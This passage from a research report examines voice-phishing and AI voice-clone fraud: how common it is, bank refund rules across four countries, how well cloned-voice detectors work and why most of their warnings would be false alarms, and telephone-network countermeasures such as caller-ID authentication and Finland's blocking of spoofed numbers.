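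Voice phishing was the most common starting point for break-ins to cloud services, accounting for 23%. SecurityWeek attributes this largely to two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, so the percentage could fall quickly if the police caught their key members.

Researchers quoted by the North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) describe two such campaigns. In the first half of 2025, attackers phoned employees and persuaded them to hand over login details and approve a rogue version of a genuine business application, which gave the attackers access to company data. The victims later received extortion demands. Another group had been targeting help desk staff since at least early 2022.

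Other sources put the share of voice phishing in a similar range, although each counts something different. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, mostly from 2025. In 6% of them, the attacker won someone's trust with an invented story, often by voice but sometimes by email or text. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* summarises IBM's study of 602 organisations, which found voice or text phishing in 17% of attacks, at an average cost of $5.29 million. Help-desk-style impersonation appeared in 13% and cost an average of $5.23 million. These costs are for a whole breach, so they can't be compared with the amount stolen in a single payment.

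Verizon also compared simulated attacks that companies run on their own staff. The median success rate was 40% higher for phone calls and texts than for emails, so if emails fooled 5% of staff, calls and texts would fool about 7%. The result comes from only 35 campaigns and doesn't separate calls from texts.

None of these sources gives the share of callers who used a synthetic voice. Kutscher (2026) writes in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* that breaches did not become the direct result of AI in 2025, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures. The group that has been calling help desks since early 2022 started before live voice conversion was widely available. It hardly needed a clone, because help desk staff at a big company can't recognise thousands of colleagues by voice. A convincing story and some facts about the employee being impersonated matter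 much more.

Executives are an exception, since many people know their voices. McWalters (2026), in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, reports for Google that attackers build clones from speeches and earnings calls and use them on help desks. McWalters cites investigations by Google and Mandiant but doesn't give the number of cases. McWalters also quotes the 23% figure for cloud break-ins, which counts all voice phishing, not just cloned voices. The article's figure of around $200 billion in annual losses has no source or definition and is nearly ten times what the FBI recorded for all cybercrime in 2025.

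NCC Group's test calls showed that a caller using a cloned voice can get a password reset, but nobody has published how often criminals do this. Mandiant could help by reporting how many of its cases have a surviving recording of the call, and how many of those recordings contain synthetic speech.

### Using a customer's own voice

Criminals can also use a cloned voice to impersonate an organisation's customer. Ramsey's *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* describes a case identified by National Trading Standards, a UK consumer protection body. A cold caller invites the victim, often an older person, to answer a "lifestyle survey" and collects personal, health and financial details. The criminals clone the victim's voice from the call. Without the victim's knowledge, they then use the clone to set up direct debits, which allow an organisation to collect money from the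 victim's bank account.

The victim only has to believe that the survey is real. The clone deceives the organisation that accepts a spoken agreement as proof of consent. An organisation that has never heard the customer would accept any plausible voice, so the clone probably matters most later, when the customer disputes the payment and someone plays back the recording of the supposed agreement.

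Ramsey does not give the number of victims or the total loss, or explain how investigators established that the voices were synthetic. The case is evidence that a public body takes the method seriously, but not that the method is common.

Under the UK's Direct Debit Guarantee, the customer's bank must refund a direct debit that the customer never agreed to, and the bank can reclaim the money from the organisation that collected it. The loss therefore tends to fall on that organisation, but the customer bears it if the monthly sums are small and they don't check their statements.

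Banks face a related risk from voice biometrics, software that checks a caller's voice against a stored sample. A good clone might pass the check, but UK figures show no sign of large losses so far. UK Finance counted £7.9 million of telephone banking fraud in 2025, down 53% in a year and the lowest sum it has ever reported. The average loss fell from about £4,500 to £2,700. UK Finance still considers voice biometrics effective, though it notes that customers use telephone banking less than they used to.

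### Who refunds a deceived customer?

Banks commonly have to refund unauthorised payments, which a criminal makes without the victim's consent. Countries differ widely on whether banks must refund authorised payments, which victims make themselves while deceived. Voice AI can lead to either. A grandmother who sends bail money after hearing a clone of her grandson's voice has authorised the payment. If a criminal uses a clone of her own voice to instruct her bank, the payment is unauthorised.

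The UK has the most generous rule of the four compared here. Since 7 October 2024, a bank must refund a customer who was tricked by a fraudster into making a transfer, normally within five business days. The bank that received the money owes half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, sets out the limits. Refunds are capped at £85,000 per claim. The bank may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse a refund if the customer ignored warnings or was otherwise too careless. It can do neither if the customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist. According to The Paypers, the regulator first proposed a cap of £415,000 and lowered it after the industry objected.

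For example, if a woman transfers £100,000 to someone posing as her bank, she gets £85,000 back, with each bank paying £42,500, and loses £15,000 unless her bank chooses to pay more. The rule covers only UK bank transfers, so she gets nothing under it if she withdraws the £100,000 and gives it to a courier. Victims of shock calls who hand over cash would have no claim for the same reason. The rule also excludes payments abroad and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

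Individuals, charities and the smallest businesses can use the rule, but larger companies can't. Arup and the energy firm would have had no claim even if the rule had existed at the time, because Arup's employee made the payments in Hong Kong and the energy firm sent its money to Hungary. UK businesses lost £75.6 million to authorised payment fraud in 2025 and got £34.6 million (46%) back, compared with 64% for personal accounts.

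In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, but gives them no general right to a refund of authorised ones. A transfer counts as unauthorised if a caller talks a customer into revealing a password and then moves the money, but not if the caller persuades the customer to send it. A company whose employee sends a wire transfer on the orders of someone impersonating its chief executive usually bears the loss unless it can recover the money.

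Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, divides some losses among banks, phone companies and customers. It covers phishing in which the victim enters login details on a fake website or app. The bank pays if it failed in duties such as sending prompt transaction alerts. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block fraudulent text messages, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework does not cover authorised payments or login details that victims read out over the phone, so it does little for victims of voice phishing.

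Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act of 2025 requires banks, phone companies and online platforms to take reasonable steps against scams once the government has designated their sector. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed to take those steps, but no company owes a refund merely because a scam succeeded. Regulators can also impose fines of about A$50 million.

| Country | What a customer can claim after a cloned relative persuades them to make a domestic bank transfer | Who pays |
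|---|---|---|
| UK | Up to £85,000, unless the customer was too careless | The sending and receiving banks, half each |
| United States | No general right to a refund | Usually the customer |
| Singapore | Nothing under the framework | Usually the customer |
| Australia | Compensation if a company failed in its duties | The company at fault, otherwise the customer |

### What the UK rule changed

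Published refund rates for the UK range from 64% to 97% because they leave out different losses. Frontier calculates that banks refunded 65% of the money customers lost to authorised fraud within the UK, up from 54% before the refund rule. The Payment Systems Regulator reports that banks now refund 97% of the claims the rule covers. For the first year, it reported 88% by value, or £173 million. FStech's *PSR reveals 88% of money lost to APP scams reimbursed* (2025) presents this as the share of all money lost, but the figure leaves out claims that banks judged ineligible.

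A customer's chance of a refund also depends on the bank. Frontier found that refund rates ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, though some of that gap exists because firms record claims differently. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had been careless, while others never used that exception.

Making banks pay probably changed how they behave. The rule increased costs most for firms that had not joined an earlier voluntary refund scheme, and those firms reported the biggest changes. One told Frontier that its chief executive had led a review of fraud controls. The firm then introduced new detection models, held back risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Banks already in the voluntary scheme mostly said the rule sped up work they had already planned.

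Banks also had a new reason to look for criminals among their own customers, because the receiving bank now pays half. The five firms that received the most fraudulent money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't cut theirs at all. Firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the worst firms had rates 25 to 40 times as high as the best.

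Total fraud also fell. Frontier estimates that customers lost about 21% less per month to authorised transfers in the first year of the rule than in 2023, or £73 million less a year. There was no comparison group, because the rule applied to all firms at once. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) found that losses in the first half of 2024, before the rule took effect, were already 18% lower than a year earlier. Banks had known the final rules since December 2023 and may have acted early, which is why Frontier left those months out of its comparison. But fraud may also have been falling for other reasons.

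UK Finance's figures seem to contradict this, with authorised fraud up 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. But UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it, while Frontier counts it when the payment was made. Victims can take more than a year to discover investment scams, which grew the most, so many of the 2025 cases probably began before the rule. Victims of impersonation usually discover the fraud much sooner, and losses to fraudsters who posed as the police, a bank or another organisation fell to £92.4 million, the lowest since comparable records began in 2020.

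Some fraud has moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Frontier estimates that individuals' losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule.

The rule costs firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year for prevention and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole rise in transfers abroad, and if scams that victims have yet to report fell as much as the others, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier thinks the true benefit is higher because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, but nobody can measure how much.

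The total that banks refund has hardly changed, because they refund a larger share of a smaller amount. They recover only 16% of that total and bear the rest, which stays with the criminals.

### Do refunds make customers careless?

If people expect their money back, they may take less care, and some may invent a scam to claim a refund. Frontier found no evidence that people had become less careful. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value for carelessness and 0.5% because they concluded the customer had made up the story.

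Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because banks told Frontier that the carelessness exception is hard to use even when they think it applies. A few also suspect that more claims are invented than they can prove. The number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly in small purchases, where carelessness is most likely to show. Frontier attributes part of that rise to fraudsters splitting one scam into several payments.

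In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and only half of the victims had asked for a refund. Refunds can't make people careless if they don't know about them, so the first year is a weak test of that objection. The objection should matter least in distress scams, since a woman who believes her grandson is in jail is unlikely to be thinking about her bank's refund policy.

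Phone companies pay nothing under the UK rule, although phone fraud has barely fallen. UK Finance traces 28% of authorised fraud losses in 2025 to phone calls and text messages, down from 45% in 2022. But banks could not establish the origin of 24% of the losses in 2025, compared with 4% in 2022. Excluding those losses, the share fell only from 47% to 37%. Applying these adjusted shares to total losses, which rose over the same period, gives roughly £227 million in 2022 and £212 million in 2025. UK Finance wants phone and technology companies to contribute to the cost of fraud. Its members would benefit, but some of Frontier's interviewees also argued for this, because those companies may be better placed to stop a scam before it reaches the bank.

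## Can software detect a cloned voice during a call?

Software detects cloned voices far better than people do. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, tested three detectors on role-played phone calls. The best one overall caught 88.2% of the clones that callers fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker, while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine speech. But genuine calls probably outnumber cloned ones so heavily that if a phone company screened every call, most of the warnings would be false.

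### How a detector decides

Developers train a detector on thousands of recordings labelled as genuine or synthetic, and it learns which features separate the two. *SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these features. For example, synthetic speech often lacks the faint noise that a microphone adds and has the wrong amount of energy at high frequencies. The trained detector scores each new recording, and a higher score means the voice is more likely to be synthetic.

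A detector warns when a voice's score exceeds a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms about genuine voices but misses more fakes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine voices flagged, so a rate of 5% means that at that threshold the detector misses 5% of fakes and flags 5% of genuine voices. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

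A detector can have a low equal error rate and still perform poorly at the threshold a phone company would need. On recordings from ASVspoof 5, a recent international competition, Delgado's best overall detector had an equal error rate of 3.8%. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it missed 33.8% of the fakes.

Testers also use the correct answers to set the threshold that gives the equal error rate, and nobody has those answers during a real call. In *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), the organisers tested systems at a threshold fixed in advance. The system that best separated fake from genuine speech classified every recording the same way, because its scores were on the wrong scale. A simple conversion of the scores fixed most of the problem, but a company would have to know that it needed one.

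### Laboratory tests and recordings from the internet

The ASVspoof 5 competition for detecting fake speech attracted 53 teams. Its recordings come from almost 2,000 people reading English audiobooks, and the fakes in the final test came from systems that were absent from the training data. Four of the leading teams later tested their detectors on other collections. The detectors had equal error rates of 3.3% to 4.3% on ASVspoof 5, but 6.9% to 14.7% on internet clips of celebrities and politicians, and 10.4% to 26.6% on recordings from earlier ASVspoof competitions.

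Detectors did even worse on fakes that people had circulated. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that social media users and visitors to a detection website had flagged as suspicious. Three freely available detectors with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on their original tests scored 0.43 to 0.58 on this audio, about as good as guessing. After further training on part of the new collection, they reached 0.88 to 0.92, so much of the failure came from outdated training data.

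The best commercial detector that Chandra and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.93 and classified 89% of clips correctly. It missed 16% of the fakes, and the published figures imply that it flagged roughly 7% of the genuine clips. These results may overstate its accuracy, because when the researchers could not trace a clip's origin, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake.

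Newer systems do much better on public tests. The *Speech DF Arena* leaderboard (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on 14 datasets. *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported an equal error rate of 1.5% across all 14, the lowest on the leaderboard. Commercial systems from Modulate, Resemble AI and Hiya scored 1.6%, 2.1% and 2.3%, and the best open system scored 9.5%.

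| Detector | Laboratory recordings | Internet clips of celebrities and politicians |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST, an open detector from 2022 | 0.8% (ASVspoof 2019) | 43.0% |
| Four leading ASVspoof 5 entries | 3.3–4.3% (ASVspoof 5) | 6.9–14.7% |
| Teffic-Audio, 2026 | 1.4% (ASVspoof 5) | 1.3% |

These equal error rates show real progress, but the leaderboard's collections are public, so developers can tune their systems to them. Lin and colleagues also trained their detector on the official training portions of some collections. It still had an error rate of 7.0% on one collection, which they describe as sensitive to compression and transmission.

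Accuracy claims for individual products deserve more caution. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the 98% accuracy reported for one published voice-scam detector came from a test of a few dozen clips.

### Why a phone call is harder

A detector partly learns the flaws of the speech generators in its training data, so it can miss speech from a new one. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that the main test collections contain no speech from several generators released in 2024 and 2025. But newer voices aren't always harder to detect. For ASVspoof 5 teams that trained only on the competition's data, the hardest fakes to detect came from an old system that splices together recorded fragments, and two modern cloning systems were among the easiest.

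A traditional phone line also removes sound above 4 kilohertz, where many of the flaws lie. SENTRY, a detector that Banerjee and colleagues designed to run inside the phone network, had an equal error rate of 1.25% on high-quality audio and 5.05% on audio that had passed through a simulated phone line. The two sets contained different voices and generators, so the phone line may not explain the whole difference. SENTRY's training data also included every generator used in the two sets.

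Features that survive a phone line are not necessarily useful for detecting fakes. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, trained a simple detector on 36 features of clean speech. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% on clean speech to 23.5% on compressed speech. A version that used only four features, all related to the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, had a smaller increase, from 17.0% to 22.9%, but was almost as inaccurate on compressed speech.

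Compression can also make a genuine voice look fake. Some newer compression software turns speech into numerical codes and rebuilds the sound at the other end, much as VALL-E builds a cloned voice. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that two such methods mainly made genuine speech harder to recognize as genuine at low data rates, while another mainly made fakes harder to catch. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that the most fragile detectors were those trained with rebuilt genuine speech as a stand-in for fakes, which had taught them to treat traces of compression as evidence of fakery.

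Noise reduction can have a similar effect. *AUDDT* (2025), a set of tools for testing detectors on 31 collections, warns that a sensitive detector may mistake traces of noise reduction for signs of manipulation. Call platforms don't disclose how their processing works, so laboratory simulations may not reproduce it. For *RTCFake* (2026), Xue, Yi and colleagues therefore sent genuine and fake speech through Zoom and similar services. They released about 600 hours of recordings, pairing the versions from before and after transmission.

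Background sound also makes detection less accurate. In Chandra's collection, even the retrained detectors were about 8% less accurate on clips with background noise and 18% less on clips with music, where they missed many more fakes. A fraudster could add hospital or street noise to a distress call, which would also make the story more believable.

A detector may also have very little speech to analyze. Delgado and colleagues averaged their results over decisions made after 2, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 seconds of speech. If a fake grandson sobs a few words and hands the phone to a fake lawyer who speaks in a natural voice, the detector may get only a couple of seconds of cloned speech.

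### The best evidence from phone calls

Delgado and colleagues at Microsoft had 80 participants role-play genuine and fraudulent calls to bank staff. The participants used ten speech generators, at least 16 types of phone and five types of loudspeaker. The detectors had not been trained on any of these recordings.

Adding training recordings that had already passed through a phone call helped more than using a larger model. With the full mix of training data, a small model caught 89.4% of the clones fed directly into the phone, slightly more than a model about 90 times its size, though the larger model was much better at catching clones played from a loudspeaker. Lin and colleagues also cut their equal error rate from 5.4% to 1.5% by adding simulated noise, compression and lost data to the training recordings.

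The Microsoft test is much closer to real fraud than a set of audiobook readings, but it included only 1,143 genuine clips. The 1% false alarm rate is about 11 of them, and a test of this size could not reliably measure a rate of 0.1%. The fakes also came from software that reads text aloud, whereas live voice conversion keeps a human speaker's timing and hesitations and may leave different traces.

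### Why most warnings would be wrong

Nobody knows the base rate, the share of all calls that contain a cloned voice, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose one call in 1,000 is cloned, and a detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 2% of genuine calls. In 100,000 calls, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 cloned calls and wrongly flag 1,998 of the 99,900 genuine ones.

correct warnings = 100 × 95% = 95

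false alarms = 99,900 × 2% = 1,998

share of warnings that are correct = 95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) = 4.5%

About 21 warnings in every 22 would be wrong. The table shows how the result changes with the base rate and the detector.

| Cloned calls | Clones caught | Genuine calls flagged | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 2% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.5% (Teffic-Audio's leaderboard result) | 1.5% | 6% |
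| 1 in 1,000 | 88.2% (Microsoft test, clones fed into the phone) | 1% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 2% | 71% |

Catching more clones hardly helps, because nearly all the software's errors are false alarms on genuine calls. Cutting false alarms to one in every 1,000 genuine calls makes about half the warnings correct.

Hiya's figures suggest that an American answers about 70 unidentified calls a year. With the detector in the first row, that person would get a false warning every eight or nine months and a correct one about every 15 years, so they would probably be ignoring the warnings by the time a correct one came.

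Checking a call repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a detector made ten independent checks during a call and flagged 2% of genuine speech each time, it would flag 18% of genuine calls at least once. The real figure would be lower because errors tend to cluster in the same calls. SENTRY reduces false alarms by averaging its scores over time.

A detector is more useful where clones are more common. A company could check only callers who ask its help desk for a new password, and a bank could check only callers who request a large transfer. If one in 20 of those callers used a cloned voice, 71% of the warnings would be correct.

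### Whose voices do detectors get wrong?

Detectors tend to raise more false alarms on men's voices than on women's. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test of six detectors in which genuine male voices were systematically more likely to trigger a warning. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites another study that found higher accuracy on female voices. A genuine call from a grandson may therefore be more likely to trigger a warning than one from a granddaughter.

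*SCDF* (2025) compared detectors across groups of speakers and found that performance generally declined with the speaker's age and was worst for people aged 70 and over. This may matter little in distress scams, where the cloned voice usually belongs to someone younger, but it matters more when an older customer phones a bank that screens callers for clones.

Most training data is in English, and the retrained detectors in Deepfake-Eval-2024 were about 7% less accurate on other languages. Wang, Delgado and colleagues warn that a detector trained on English may do worse on languages missing from its training data, though adding synthetic English speech with foreign accents can reduce the problem. Research summarised in *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* also found differences by accent. The Microsoft phone test included several demographic groups, but 80 participants are too few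 to give reliable error rates for each.

### Asking the caller to do something difficult

In a challenge-response test, the person or software receiving the call asks the caller to do something that is hard for voice-cloning software to imitate. Mittal, Hegde and Memon proposed this for video calls in *Gotcha* (2023). On the phone, the request might be to whisper, hum a tune or speak with a hand over the mouth.

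Live voice conversion relies on the sounds and melody of ordinary speech, so it may glitch obviously when the caller is asked to whisper, which removes the melody, or to hum, which removes the words. An AI caller that only reads out text might not be able to hum at all. But developers can train their systems on whispers and humming, so any particular test may stop working. Results from video apply only partly to phone calls, because there is no face to check.

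Challenges make most sense as a second check. SENTRY can log a suspicious call, challenge the caller or end the call, depending on the score. In the illustration above, suppose everyone who triggers a warning gets a challenge that also catches 95% of clones and wrongly fails 2% of genuine callers. If the two tests make unrelated errors, 69% of the callers who fail both are clones, compared with 4.5% of those who trigger the first warning. The true figure would probably be lower, since a bad line could cause errors in both tests.

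A frightened relative may be unable or unwilling to hum on request, and a fraudster can imitate that reluctance. Such challenges also can't detect a fraudster who uses no voice-cloning software.

### Watermarks

A provider of synthetic voices can hide an inaudible pattern, called a watermark, in the speech it generates that software can check for. Bhatti and colleagues describe recent methods that build the watermark into the component that produces the sound. A well-designed watermark would rarely appear in a genuine voice by chance, so checking for one could avoid most of the false alarms that make ordinary detectors impractical.

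Checking for a watermark identifies synthetic speech only from providers that add one. NCC Group's consultants trained their own model on a laptop, and a criminal who did the same could leave the watermark out, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a voice is genuine. A phone line or loudspeaker may also damage the watermark. Finding a watermark doesn't show that a call is fraudulent either, because many legitimate companies use synthetic voices.

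### Judging what the caller says

Software can instead analyse the conversation, and so catch human fraudsters too. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 571 scam calls released by the Korean police, in which the caller posed as a prosecutor. They trained small language models to judge whether a conversation was a scam, predict the scammer's next sentence and explain its purpose. The best model was right 98% of the time.

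Three commercial chatbots without this training did worse. On average, they flagged nearly half of the harmless conversations, while the trained model flagged about 2%. The false positive figures, 0.24 for the chatbots and 0.01 for the trained model, are lower because they are shares of all the test conversations, only half of which were harmless. The chatbots were older models, including GPT-4o, so current ones may do much better.

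Scams of all kinds are more common than cloned-voice calls, so software that looks for any scam would be right in a larger share of its warnings than equally accurate software that looks only for clones. If one call in 50 were a scam, a system that caught 98% of scams and flagged 2% of harmless calls would be right in half of its warnings. But all the harmless conversations in Kim's data were scenarios in which a real police officer issues a summons. These are hard to tell apart from a fake-prosecutor scam, but they don't show how often the software would flag a call from a bank, a debt collector or a daughter who needs money.

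A warning is most useful before the victim has given anything away. Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026), in *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, tested whether software could forecast a scammer's next moves in 5,645 synthetic Chinese conversations. They measured average precision, which is 1 when the software ranks every moment that leads to a demand above every moment that doesn't. One of the best models scored 0.95 at predicting a request for information within the scammer's next three turns, but 0.58 at predicting a demand for money. A score of 0.58 is far above the 0.03 expected from guessing, but not good enough to block calls automatically. The test also assumed that the call had already been identified as a scam.

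Triantafyllopoulos, Spiesberger and colleagues (2025), in *Vishing*, suggest listening for signs of deception and persuasion in the caller's voice and for signs that the victim is being drawn in. An app could then avoid unnecessary warnings by staying silent when the victim has already seen through the scam. But much of the data on deceptive speech comes from staged deception, such as mock thefts, and may not apply to professional fraudsters. The app would also have to listen to every call.

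Distress scams are the hardest case for software that judges only the words spoken. A grandson who really has crashed his car may also cry, ask for money and beg his grandmother not to tell his parents. Because the words may be identical, the software would need other evidence of who is speaking.

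## Which other countermeasures have been shown to work?

Stopping foreign callers from showing a domestic number has the best field evidence of any measure that acts before a call. Banks can still stop or freeze some payments after a victim has been deceived. Workplace training against phishing emails is the most rigorously tested measure, and it barely works. The usual advice to families, to agree on a code word and call the relative back, is sensible but untested.

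| When it acts | Measure | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Authenticating the caller's number | Field data: bulk callers adapted | Genuine calls marked as spam |
| Before the call | Blocking numbers that others have reported | Field data: stops a small share of calls | Some genuine calls blocked |
| Before the call | Stopping foreign calls from showing domestic numbers | Field data: large falls in Finland | Some genuine callers appear as "unknown" |
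| Before the call | Rules on AI robocalls, consent checks on voice cloning | Untested | Extra steps for legitimate users |
| Before the call | Workplace phishing training | Randomised trials: little or no effect | Staff time |
| During the call | Calling back, code words | Plausible but untested | Almost none |
| During the call | Live warnings | Randomised experiment that measured only suspicion | False alarms, loss of privacy |
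| At payment | Training bank staff | Controlled comparison: large effect | Awkward questions for genuine customers |
| At payment | Holds, payee-name checks, trusted contacts | Plausible, with little separate evidence | Delayed genuine payments |
| After payment | Freezing transfers | Field data: over half the money in the cases handled | Works only if the victim reports quickly |

### Authenticating the number

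Caller-ID authentication is meant to expose faked numbers. In the US system, STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company that puts a call onto the network adds a digital signature that the receiving company can check. The signature carries one of three grades:

- **A** means that the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number.
- **B** means that it knows the customer but has not verified the number.
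- **C** means that it can vouch for neither, as with many calls from abroad.

The FCC, the US communications regulator, required most phone companies to adopt the system by the end of June 2021. Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024), in *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, examined its effect using a call trap that received more than 10 million calls between April 2019 and May 2024. About 60% of the unwanted calls carried a signature in November 2021 and about 80% in May 2024, and by 2024 about half had an A-level attestation.

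Bulk callers had adapted by using real phone numbers, for which a phone company can truthfully give an A grade. The grade verifies the number, not the honesty of the person using it.

Other callers get an A they should not get. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. In 2024 the phone company Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls that used a faked number and played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The FCC blames dishonest phone companies and vague standards, which let each company decide what counts as a right to use a number.

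Many ordinary calls still arrive without a signature, because older parts of the phone network can't carry one. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) put the share of calls that arrive signed at 54.8%. According to the GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), phone companies signed 85% of the traffic between the largest US carriers in 2025, but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones. Both sets of figures come from companies that sell call-authentication services. If they are roughly right, a missing signature is a poor sign of fraud, because many ordinary calls lack one and most of the calls in Prasad's trap had one.

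Unwanted calls to the trap fell by between 25% and 50% over the five years. Prasad and colleagues could not attribute the fall to any single cause. Reported fraud losses rose over part of the same period.

The FCC (2025) has also proposed that phone companies show a verified caller name as well as a number. This could help someone who gets a call from a supposed bank. It would help less against distress scams, because the victim would expect a grandson calling from a police station to use an unfamiliar phone.

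### Blocking known numbers

Phone companies and apps block numbers that have already made unwanted calls. Prasad and colleagues calculated the largest share of calls that a list of such numbers could stop. A list built from one trap's own calls would have stopped 43% of the calls to that trap, and the equivalent list for a second trap, run by a company, would have stopped 55%. But people need protection from numbers that have called somebody else, and lists were much less effective against those. A list built from consumer complaints would have stopped at most 21% of the calls to the first trap and 12% of those to the second. Even these figures are too high, because they assume that the complaint always came before the call, when in most cases the traps recorded the number first.

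Dialling is cheap, so if a countermeasure cuts a gang's successes by 20%, the gang can make up for it by placing 25% more calls. Some callers avoid blocking and spam labels by sending a message straight to voicemail without ringing the phone. Prasad and colleagues found 362 campaigns that did this. Fraudsters could deliver a cloned-voice clip the same way.

Acting against the phone companies that carry illegal calls may work better than blocking numbers. The FTC sent 31 enforcement letters to companies that bring foreign calls into the United States. In the first trap, 1,925 campaigns (sets of calls playing nearly the same recording) matched the recordings in those letters. Eight were still active in 2024, and Prasad and colleagues conclude that about 99% of the targeted campaigns stopped.

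That figure probably overstates the effect of the letters. There was no comparison group, campaigns often end on their own, and a gang that records a new message counts as a new campaign. The letters also came late, since the trap had recorded the targeted campaigns an average of 387 days before the calls investigators used as evidence. The most resilient campaign, which threatened to cut off people's electricity, spread its calls over ten phone companies.

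### Foreign calls that show domestic numbers

A gang abroad can make a call look local by faking a domestic number. Finland has done the most to stop this. From July 2022, it required phone companies to block foreign calls that faked Finnish landline numbers, and in October 2023 it extended the rule to mobile numbers.

According to *Obligations of the Regulation come into effect* (2023), by the Finnish communications agency Traficom, Finns lost about €7.1 million to tech support scam calls in 2020 and 2021, but only €600 in 2022, after phone companies began blocking foreign calls that showed fake Finnish landline numbers. In the first two weeks of a similar block for mobile numbers, about 60% of the foreign calls showing a Finnish mobile number were fake, and on several days phone companies stopped more than 200,000 calls.

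The collapse in losses seems to have started before the rule. *Scam call and payment fraud prevention*, an account of the scheme by the European crime-prevention network EUCPN, puts criminals' proceeds for 2022 below €3,000. If that figure covers the same scams over the whole year, losses were already tiny in the six months before landline blocking became compulsory. This is probably because Elisa, a large Finnish phone company, had begun blocking voluntarily in 2021. There is no comparison country to show what would have happened without the blocks, so something else may also have driven the gangs away.

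The number of faked calls also fell. The *Weekly review* (2025) from Finland's cyber security centre, NCSC-FI, reports that as many as 90% of calls from abroad to Finnish numbers once had a falsified caller ID, but that this share fell to about 10% and then to 3%. In Sweden, the phone company Telia expected its block on faked landline numbers to cut incoming international calls by 20%, according to the trade site Commsrisk.

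Fraudsters respond by using numbers the block doesn't cover. Traficom warned that they could still hide their number or call from foreign numbers beginning +29, which resemble the 0295 numbers of Finnish authorities.

The same thing probably happened in Britain. BT stopped up to a million calls a day in the first month after it began blocking foreign calls that showed UK landline numbers. UK rules still allowed foreign calls that showed UK mobile numbers, to avoid blocking British travellers. Several phone companies told Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, that scammers seemed to be switching to mobile numbers, according to its *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026). Mobile operators reported to Ofcom about six times as many incoming calls with UK mobile numbers as they knew their travelling customers had made. Some of the rest are legitimate, such as calls from businesses that use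 internet phone services, but Ofcom thinks criminals probably make tens or even hundreds of millions of these calls a year.

From 15 July 2027, UK phone companies should hide the number on calls from abroad that show a UK mobile number, unless they can verify it. They can verify it when a traveller calls over 4G or 5G, because the call passes through the traveller's UK network. Calls over 2G and 3G may not, so some genuine travellers will show up as "number withheld".

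Hiding the number will stop fewer scams than blocking the call. In Ofcom's survey, 24% of people said they were likely to answer an unfamiliar UK mobile number and 17% a withheld one. If people behave as they say, hiding the number would cut the share of these calls that people answer by about 29%. Losses from the calls would fall by the same proportion if the later stages of the scam were unaffected. They may fall further, because a hidden number also makes the fraudster's story less believable.

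These measures also matter for calls that use cloned voices. In the small experiment with relatives and friends, the trusted number may have persuaded people as much as the voice did. A fraudster abroad who can't display the grandson's number has to explain why he is using another phone. However, the UK change doesn't cover WhatsApp calls or scammers who use real UK SIM cards.

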